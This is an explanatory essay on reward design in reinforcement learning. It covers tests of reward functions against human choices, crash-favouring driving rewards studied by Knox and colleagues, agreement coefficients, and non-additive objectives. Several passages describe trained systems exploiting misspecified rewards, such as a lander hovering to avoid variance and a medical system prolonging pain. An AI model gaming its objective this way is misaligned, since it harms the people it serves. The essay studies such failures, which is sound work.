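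Sometimes how much a reward counts depends on the rewards that come after it. In *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, people have limited attention and pay more of it to larger rewards. If you expect £30 today and £20 next month, and the £20 becomes £3,020, the £30 counts for less. The weights on the rewards add up to one, so the value of a sequence is a weighted average, and adding a small reward at the end can lower it. We can't work out today how much the £30 should count from any record of the past. We would have to correct for this when the later reward arrives, by an amount that depends on the whole sequence.

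More detail can't help people who violate the independence axiom. If Rohde and Yu's results aren't mostly noise, that includes most of their subjects.

A richer description can make people's preferences additive but preserve a mistake in them. To apply the peak-end rule, we need to record only the worst moment so far and the latest one. After each step of the series 2, 5, 8, 4, the score is −2, −5, −8 and −6. If each step's reward is the change in the score, the rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2. These add up correctly to −6, but the last is a positive reward for five more minutes of pain. A machine that learned these rewards from patients' ratings would prolong painful procedures even for patients who would have asked it to stop.

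## Testing a reward function against people's choices

Engineers can often find out that a reward function is wrong before they train anything. They take two trajectories that everybody ranks the same way, add up the rewards for each, and check whether the totals give the same ranking.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied tests of this kind to self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 in depth. Nine of those 10 left out details of the task, so they had to write to the researchers.

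In 13 of the 19 publications, some rewards were for behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, instead of outcomes. These hints can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged. Eight of the 10 papers had such hints, but none of the eight discussed a guarantee of this kind.

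### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everybody would rather leave the car parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the 10 reward functions, and in seven of these the crash had the higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.) Here are four of the nine, without discounting:

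| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 1 km in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Turning left at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

In the first row, every metre of progress earns 1, wrecking the car costs 0.00002 and leaving the lane costs 2. The 500 metres before the crash easily make up for it. (For the crowd, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the paper's later results.)

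The last two reward functions rank the three outcomes correctly, but this doesn't show how much risk they allow. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even gamble, which they call the indifference point. It is the probability $p$ of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For the left turn, this gives

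$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

At this point the car completes about 5.06 turns for every crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway through the next one, so the car drives 5.56 × 20 metres, or 0.11 km, per collision. A car that crashes less often earns more reward by driving than by staying parked. For the crowd, the break-even point is 1.02 km per collision. The other seven reward functions have no break-even point, because driving earns more even if every trip ends in a crash.

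Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a collision about once every 2,000 km. They assume alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of that age would have one roughly every 75,000 km. Since the law lets sober teenagers drive and forbids drunk driving, these figures give a rough idea of how much risk Americans accept. The left-turn task would need a crash penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require even the drunk teenager's level of safety.

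The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police and cover whole journeys, while a left turn at an intersection is one of the riskier parts of a drive. But this is unlikely to explain an 18,000-fold difference. Discounting doesn't explain it either, since the discount factor of 0.99 that the engineers used in training raises the break-even point for the left turn only to about 0.14 km.

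An engineer might defend the small crash penalties because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They can then use the true reward to decide whether the car is ready for the road.

Gambles can also expose faults unrelated to safety. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway then has the same expected reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

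### Working out rewards from answers

Engineers can also ask the questions first and calculate the rewards from the answers, as Bowling and colleagues do in their procedure based on break-even gambles. For the delivery robot's three events, the procedure needs seven outcomes: each event once, each event twice in a row, and no event.

Suppose the company ranks two deliveries best and two injuries worst. To place the other five outcomes between these extremes, the engineers might ask whether the company prefers one delivery for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of two injuries and a 50% chance of two deliveries. They would then lower or raise the chance of injuries depending on the answer. If each question halves the remaining range, 14 questions determine, to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the chance at which the company is indifferent, so the five outcomes take about 70 questions.

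Suppose the company gives these answers:

| Outcome | Break-even chance of two injuries | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| *Delivered, delivered* | 0% | 1.9 |
| *Delivered* | 0.9% | 1 |
| Nothing | 1.9% | 0 |
| *Idle* | 2% | −0.1 |
| *Idle, idle* | 2.09% | −0.19 |
| *Injured* | 53.5% | −51.6 |
| *Injured, injured* | 100% | −98.1 |

An outcome's utility is the 1.9% chance for nothing minus the chance for that outcome, in percentage points. The reward for an event is the utility of that event happening once, so a delivery earns 1, an idle step −0.1 and an injury −51.6. Two deliveries have a utility of 1.9, which gives a discount of 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. The same calculation for idle steps and injuries also gives about 0.9.

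The answers have to be very precise. If the company had said 2.1% instead of 2.09% for two idle steps, the utility of those steps would be −0.2 and the discount after an idle step would be 1. Few people can tell these chances apart. The engineers can reduce the problem by using gambles with less extreme outcomes. For example, they could ask what chance of a delivery, with two idle steps otherwise, is as good as nothing. The answer would then be 16.0% for a discount of 0.9 and 16.7% for a discount of 1.

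A more serious problem is that the procedure assumes the company's preferences meet all five conditions. It can produce rewards even if they don't, because none of its questions combines two different events. The engineers can check by asking one more question, which needs no probabilities: after the robot has injured somebody, should it deliver the next parcel or stand idle? The calculated rewards favour the delivery, with a total of −50.7 against −51.7. The company may well want the robot to stop and wait for help. If $r$ is the reward for an injury and $\gamma$ the discount after it, this preference requires

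$$r - 0.1\,\gamma > r + 1 \times \gamma$$

which is impossible unless $\gamma$ is negative. Changing the penalty for an injury doesn't help, because $r$ appears on both sides.

The engineers could still use a sum of rewards if they treated a delivery right after an injury as a separate event with its own reward. But if the company reverses its preference between two policies once there is a 50% chance that the customer cancels, as it did with the 1% limit on injuries, it violates the independence axiom. Then no reward can represent its preferences, however much of the past the reward takes into account.

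Asking about every event separately is also impractical for a robot with a camera, because no two of its images are exactly the same. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, instead describe each trajectory by a few measured outcomes, such as a trip's duration and cost, and try to find a weight for each outcome. They make up pairs of trajectories and ask a person which one they would rather have. Someone who would rather save ten minutes than \$4 values a minute at more than 40 cents, and the next question splits the remaining range of possible values again. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

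Every question splits the remaining weights, so each possible answer fits some of them. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, because the answers can never conflict. But it also means the method can't detect preferences that no weighted sum fits. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would still get a definite set of weights. To catch either problem, engineers would have to ask further questions whose answers the weights already predict.

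### How designers choose rewards

Most designers use trial and error instead of such questions. They train a system, watch what it does and adjust the rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, write rewards for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The goal is for a creature on a grid to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It has to eat at every step to stay that way, and it can't eat while thirsty. The food and water are in different corners, and thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

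Only 47% of the experts chose rewards whose best policy was right for every placement of food and water. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% succeeded. The experts made errors mainly because they ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed by itself, without considering how the rewards would add up. In their comments, 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation.

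One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though the rewards look sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the furthest it can be on the smaller of the two grids in the study. Walking there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the creature never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. Staying by the water earns about 0.17 per step, because the creature is only hungry 90% of the time and both hungry and thirsty the other 10%.

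Watching trained systems doesn't reliably reveal such errors, because the behaviour also depends on the learning method. Booth and colleagues trained learners with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the learners did at the game. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). Of the 22 experts who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

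### Measuring agreement

An alternative that requires no training is to count how often a reward function ranks trajectories as a person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ are in opposite orders, the coefficient is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

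with a correction for ties. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The person ranks these three outcomes and a lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The lottery's expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but the person prefers to stay parked. The person and the reward function order the other five pairs the same way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

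Without the lottery, the reward function would score a perfect 1, and so would one with a crash return of −1 or −1,000,000. Once the lottery is included, a perfect score requires a crash return below −90. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so a score of 0.67 could mean that the car takes a deadly risk or that two nearly identical drives are in the wrong order.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers. Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the game Hungry Thirsty, guided by a ranking of 12 trajectories. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that produced better behaviour after training 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficients, they did so 93% of the time, and their rating of the workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. The ranking came from the game's own score,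 which is itself a sum over steps, so the study shows only that the coefficient helps people recognise a suitable sum when one exists.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which one of the paper's authors supplied all the human judgements by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated Moon lander. All of them saw the returns for each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The landers of those six touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were too small to show how large the benefit is. The standard error for the five who didn't see the coefficient was 20 percentage points, which means that one of them succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. The coefficient didn't save much work.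 The practitioners who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Engineers can also automate the process. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many reward functions for a racing game, and the system trains drivers only with those that agree best with earlier preferences. A second model supplies those preferences by comparing videos of the drivers, so a high coefficient shows agreement with that model's judgement, which may differ from a person's.

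### Agreement on a sample

A high coefficient doesn't establish that a person's preferences meet the conditions for a sum, even when the human judgements are reliable. For example, no sum can reproduce the ranking of nine days by their mornings and afternoons. Suppose we value poor, fair and good mornings at 0, 2 and 3.2, and poor, fair and good afternoons at 0, 1 and 2.5. The sums put 35 of the 36 pairs of days in the right order, for a coefficient of 0.94. The only error is that *fair, poor* ranks above *poor, fair*. If we asked about 15 pairs chosen at random, there would be a 58% chance that we missed this pair and found perfect agreement.

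A low coefficient doesn't refute the conditions, because the engineers may have chosen the wrong numbers. To rule out every sum, they have to show, for example with linear programming, that no step values fit the answers.

Agreement on the sample is also weak evidence of agreement on trajectories unlike those in it. Muslimani and colleagues train reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. They prove that, in the limit where this version becomes the coefficient, every reward function that ranks all the sampled pairs correctly is equally good. If the sample contains no gambles, a crash return of −1,000,000 therefore scores no better in training than one of −1.

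Training a policy makes this worse, because it pushes the policy toward trajectories with a high return, including ones that nobody has judged. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. It also proves that a sufficiently low error rules this out, but a designer who has compared 15 pairs of clips can't know whether the error is that low.

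Engineers can learn more from the same number of questions by choosing ones that could show a sum of rewards to be wrong. They can change a step that two trajectories share, swap the endings of two equally likely trajectories, or add a chance that the errand is cancelled, and see whether the person's preference changes. If it doesn't, the conditions have passed the test, but only for those trajectories. The axioms cover infinitely many lotteries, so no finite set of answers can prove that they hold.

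## Objectives that do not add up rewards

If no sum of rewards fits a person's answers, engineers can change the objective instead of the rewards. For example, they can score a trajectory by its best step, apply a function to its total reward, write the goal as a logical rule, or compare policies in pairs without scoring them. Each alternative drops at least one of the conditions that justify using a sum, and most make planning or learning harder.

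### The best step, the worst step and the average

A chemist using a program to search for a drug cares about the best compound it finds, not the total quality of everything it tries. A data connection is only as fast as its slowest link. The natural score for a trajectory is its largest reward in the first case and its smallest in the second. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards the same and changes only how they are combined.

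Their method works for scores that we can compute one step at a time, starting from the end. For the discounted maximum, the rule is

$$\max{}_\gamma(r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots) = \max\big(r_1,\; \gamma \max{}_\gamma(r_2, r_3, \dots)\big)$$

Suppose three successive compounds earn rewards of 2, 5 and 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. The last compound alone scores 3. The last two score max(5, 0.9 × 3) = 5, and all three score max(2, 0.9 × 5) = 4.5. The discounted sum for all three would be 8.93.

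Some scores need more than one running number. For an average, we keep the total and the number of steps, and divide at the end. No fixed amount of memory is enough for an exact median, so the method doesn't cover it. Here are five rules applied to three trajectories without discounting, with the winner in bold:

| Rule | Rewards 4, 4, 4 | Rewards 1, 9, 1 | Rewards 5, 5 | Numbers to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
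| Sum | **12** | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Maximum | 4 | **9** | 5 | 1 |
| Minimum | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 3.67 | **5** | 2 |
| Median | 4 | 1 | **5** | No fixed limit |

Judging a trajectory by its maximum reward violates step independence. A trajectory with rewards 2, 0 beats one with rewards 1, 0, but the two tie if we change their shared last reward to 3. No sum of rewards can represent the chemist's view that a good compound makes the lesser ones irrelevant.

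Planning with the maximum is easy when outcomes are certain, because adding the same first step to two futures never makes the better one worse than the other. It is harder when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the program has one test left and can test either a compound that is certain to score 5.5 or one with an even chance of scoring 0 or 10. If it has found nothing so far, the certain compound is better, because the risky one's expected score is only 5. If it has already found a 6, the certain compound adds nothing, while the risky one raises the expected maximum to 8. The best choice depends on earlier results, which violates memorylessness, so the program has to record its best result so far.

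Averaging each reward and then taking the maximum is different from averaging the maximum. If two independent compounds each have an even chance of scoring 0 or 10, the larger of their averages is 5, but the average of the larger score is 7.5. Tang and colleagues report that a method from 2006 averaged first by mistake. They consider both objectives useful for different purposes, but only the average of the larger score fits a chemist who will keep the better compound.

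The method can fail for average rewards even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot earned 0 on its first step and can now either take a step worth 5 and stop, or take that step and then another worth 4. Stopping gives the higher average over the remaining steps, 5 against 4.5, but continuing gives the higher average over the whole trajectory, 3 against 2.5. The method's equation for the best policy assumes that one policy is best from every state. No such policy exists here, so a planner that works backwards would stop too early.

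Products are easier to plan with when every reward is positive, because multiplying by a positive factor never changes which future has the higher expected product. A negative reward reverses the order, so the planner has to keep track of the worst future as well as the best one.

Tang and colleagues also trained a simulated Moon lander with several of these rules. With the maximum, it fired its engines aggressively and risked crashing, while with the minimum it descended cautiously. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing brings one very large reward or penalty, which raises the variance.

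In another experiment, they trained a system to invest in 11 sectors of the US stock market and to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The system averaged 1.12 in the test period, against 0.48 for the better of two earlier methods. They ran each method only five times, with standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

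### Functions of the whole return

Another option is to add up the rewards but judge the resulting lottery by something other than its average return. The company with the square-root score does this. So does an investor who looks at the average of the worst 10% of returns, called conditional value at risk.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which of these scores a planner can optimise exactly by working backwards one step at a time. They considered tasks of a fixed length without discounting, and scores that change continuously with the chances of different returns. The only ones that work are the average return and the exponential utilities

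$$U = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big]$$

and scores that rank lotteries in the same way as one of these. Here $G$ is the return. A positive $\lambda$ favours risk, a negative one avoids it, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0, $U$ approaches the average.

The reason is that a planner working backwards chooses an action in each state without knowing two things. It doesn't know which other states the robot might have reached instead, so these mustn't affect the choice. This is the independence axiom, and together with continuity it implies that the score ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function $f$ of the return. The planner also doesn't know what the robot has already earned, so adding the same amount $c$ to every return mustn't change the ranking. Two utilities that rank all lotteries alike differ only in their zero and unit, so

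$$f(z + c) = a(c) + b(c)\,f(z) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f'(z + c) = b(c)\,f'(z)$$

if $f$ is smooth. The slope of $f$ changes by the same factor over every interval of length $c$. Only straight lines and exponential curves have this property.

For example, let $\lambda = -\log 2$, so that the score depends on the average of $2^{-k}$ for $k$ good days. An even chance of two good days or two bad ones gives an average of 0.625, which is as good as 0.68 good days for certain. One good day and one bad day for certain count as 1 good day, so this company prefers the mixed days. If a good day comes first, both averages halve and the order stays the same. The company can therefore be cautious without remembering anything, but it must treat a gamble the same way whether it is rich or nearly bankrupt.

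This objective is closer to a sum of rewards than it looks. Changing the zero and unit of the utility $-2^{-k}$ gives $2 - 2^{1-k}$, which has a Markov reward if each good day halves the weight of later rewards. The exponential company's objective is therefore memoryless, though not additive.

Even with exponential utility, a fixed discount factor below 1 makes the best action depend on the date. Later gambles have smaller discounted stakes, so the company comes closer to judging them by their average. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) looks for the best policy that ignores the date, and reports finding no earlier method that learns this policy by storing a separate value for each state and action.

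Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability of each possible return, not just the average. Marthe and colleagues prove that this doesn't add any scores to the list, because the planner still has no record of the rewards the robot has received. It does help measure the risk of a given policy. If we summarise the distribution by $N$ values at each of $H$ steps, the average error in those values is at most $H^2 \Delta / (2N)$, where $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward. For 70 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 values, the limit is 2.45 on a return that can be anything from 0 to 70. In a test with these settings, the error was about half the limit.

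### Keeping the total in the state

The obvious solution is to tell the planner what the robot has earned. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number called the stock to the state and update it after each reward:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the first step counts as much as 1.11 at the second, so the stock becomes 1.11. If $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, then at every step

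$$c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t\,(c_t + G_t)$$

To control the total, the planner therefore only has to control the stock plus the rewards still to come. This works if the factor $\gamma^t$ doesn't affect how the company ranks lotteries. The square root meets this condition because multiplying every total by $\gamma^t$ multiplies every score by $\sqrt{\gamma^t}$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The planner can now turn down a gamble at the start and accept the same gamble after a good day, as the square-root company wants.

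Engineers can also choose the starting stock. Suppose a customer has room for exactly three parcels. Without discounting, the engineers can start the stock at −3, let each delivery add 1, and score the day by how close the stock is to 0 at the end. The same policy delivers five parcels if the stock starts at −5. A fixed reward per delivery can't make the policy stop at three, because if the third delivery is worth making, so is the fourth. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method in the video game Pong, where one trained system could reach various scores on request.

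A planner that also tracks the distribution of returns can use the stock to optimise some scores that violate the independence axiom, including the average of the worst 10% of returns. But the stock can take any value, so it adds a continuous dimension to the state, and Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice.

Sometimes a less detailed record than the total is enough. A company that needs two good days to win a contract, and cares about nothing else, only has to record whether it has had no good days, one, or at least two.

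### Rules written in logic

A reward machine can hold a short record like this. Another way to state such goals is linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The delivery company could write

$$\Box\,\neg\,\textit{injured} \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,\textit{delivered}$$

which means that nobody is ever injured and the robot eventually delivers a parcel. In the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, every endless trajectory makes such a formula either true or false, and policies rank by the probability that it comes out true.

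This is the expected value of a utility that is either 1 or 0, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It violates memorylessness, because all futures are equally good after an injury. Unlike in a discounted sum, an injury counts fully however late it happens, so a robot gains nothing by postponing one.

However, the formula gives one delivery the same score as twenty, while a sum of rewards can score them differently. Subramani and colleagues proved that temporal logic and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't. Their proof also covers the average reward per step over an endless task. Under this average, a robot that injures ten people in its first week and then works safely forever scores the same as one that injures nobody, which violates Koopmans's requirement that the present matters.

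Planning with a formula is manageable when engineers know the environment, because software can translate the formula into a finite set of memory states. Learning is harder because no finite amount of experience can show that a robot will never injure anyone, and an injury after a million safe steps still makes the formula false.

### Comparing policies in pairs

All of these objectives still give each policy a score, so they can't represent cyclic preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give up transitivity and compare policies directly, in a model they call a Markov decision contest.

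Suppose a driverless taxi has three driving styles, and one style beats another if it is better on two of three criteria:

| Style | Speed | Comfort | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so no reward function can rank them. In a contest, each pair of steps $x$ and $y$ has a margin $M(x, y)$, which represents how strongly the company prefers $x$ to $y$, with $M(x, y) = -M(y, x)$. Ordinary rewards are the special case $M(x, y) = r(x) - r(y)$. To compare two policies, we pick a random step from the long run of each and take the average margin. A policy is a solution if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. These are the policies that do best against their strongest rival:

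$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[M(x, y)\big], \qquad x \text{ from } \pi,\; y \text{ from } \pi'$$

If every win has a margin of 1, a taxi that always uses the same style loses to some other policy, and the only solution is to spend a third of the time in each style. If B beats A by 3, C beats B by 1 and A beats C by 2, the taxi should spend a sixth of its time in A, a third in B and half in C. The model therefore still requires numbers, but they are assigned to pairs of steps, and the company has to say how strong each preference is.

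A policy without randomness can always maximise a sum of rewards, but a contest may require a randomised one. A contest doesn't require memory, provided that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The result of a contest depends only on how often each policy takes each action in each state. A policy without memory can match the frequencies of a policy with memory by choosing each action, in each state, in the same proportions.

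The frequencies also make solutions easy to compute. In the long run, a robot must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which gives one linear equation per state. Linear programming can then search over frequencies instead of policies. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,049 policies without randomness, but Colaço Carr and colleagues' program has only 41 variables and 71 constraints. Solving time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, as it does with ordinary rewards.

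Contests, like Markov rewards, can't express the wheel-wear task, in which a robot should turn left at one building and right at the other. Contests evaluate single steps, so if both acceptable policies were solutions, every other policy would be too.

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose a learning algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration. They compared it and a variant with an earlier method that also learns from pairwise preferences, using 13 simulated control tasks, most of which ran for up to 2,048 steps. In 12 of the 13, the new algorithm's confidence interval for learning efficiency was above the earlier method's or overlapped with it, but overlap is weak evidence of an improvement. Eleven of the tasks used margins calculated from ordinary rewards, so only two involved circular preferences, which were written by programmers. The experiments show that the algorithm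 can handle long tasks, but they don't show that it represents what people want better than a sum of rewards does.

It is also unclear who should want a contest's solution. A company with circular preferences may want to reconsider them instead. Contests are better suited to pooled judgements, where the majority's judgements can be circular even though nobody has made a mistake.

### Whether to keep the sum

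David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended ordinary rewards in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is sufficient to account for intelligence. They also argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that solutions to specialised problems don't usually generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. One of their arguments is that weighted sums can't select some sensible compromises. Suppose three driving policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has the highest total. A company that wants the worse of the two scores to be as high as possible on every ride would choose the third.

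This example rules out a weighted sum of the two scores, but a single number can still represent the objective. The worse of the two scores on a ride is one number, and a company that maximises the expected value of that number satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Lexical priority, which Vamplew and colleagues also mention, is a stronger example because no single number can represent it.

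They also argue that one reward can't combine an animal's separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. A difference in urgency isn't enough to show this, since a reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. Combining the drives would be a problem if they had different discount factors, as work and play do in Pitis's example.

A taxi company has a good practical reason to record separate scores for speed and comfort, even if it adds them up in the end: goals can change. A taxi trained on the separate scores can adapt almost immediately when a passenger asks for a gentler ride, while one trained only on the total has to learn again.

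Vamplew and colleagues also reject the claim that a single reward is the general case, because a method for several rewards also works for one, but a method for one reward does not also work for several. This is correct, but a more general objective is usually harder to optimise. When the objective is a sum, a planner needs only one number for each state and can ignore how rewards at different steps are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Most alternatives do not allow this simplification.

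A sum can also be close enough when it isn't exactly right. Consider a choice between one good day and one bad day for certain, and a gamble that gives either two good days or two bad ones. At the start, the square-root company takes the gamble only if the chance of two good days is at least 70.7%. After 100 good days, its threshold is 50.12%, close to the 50% threshold of a company that maximises the plain sum. Over a small range, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so maximising the sum loses little when each decision changes the total only slightly. It can lose much more when one step has a large effect on the total, as an injury does.
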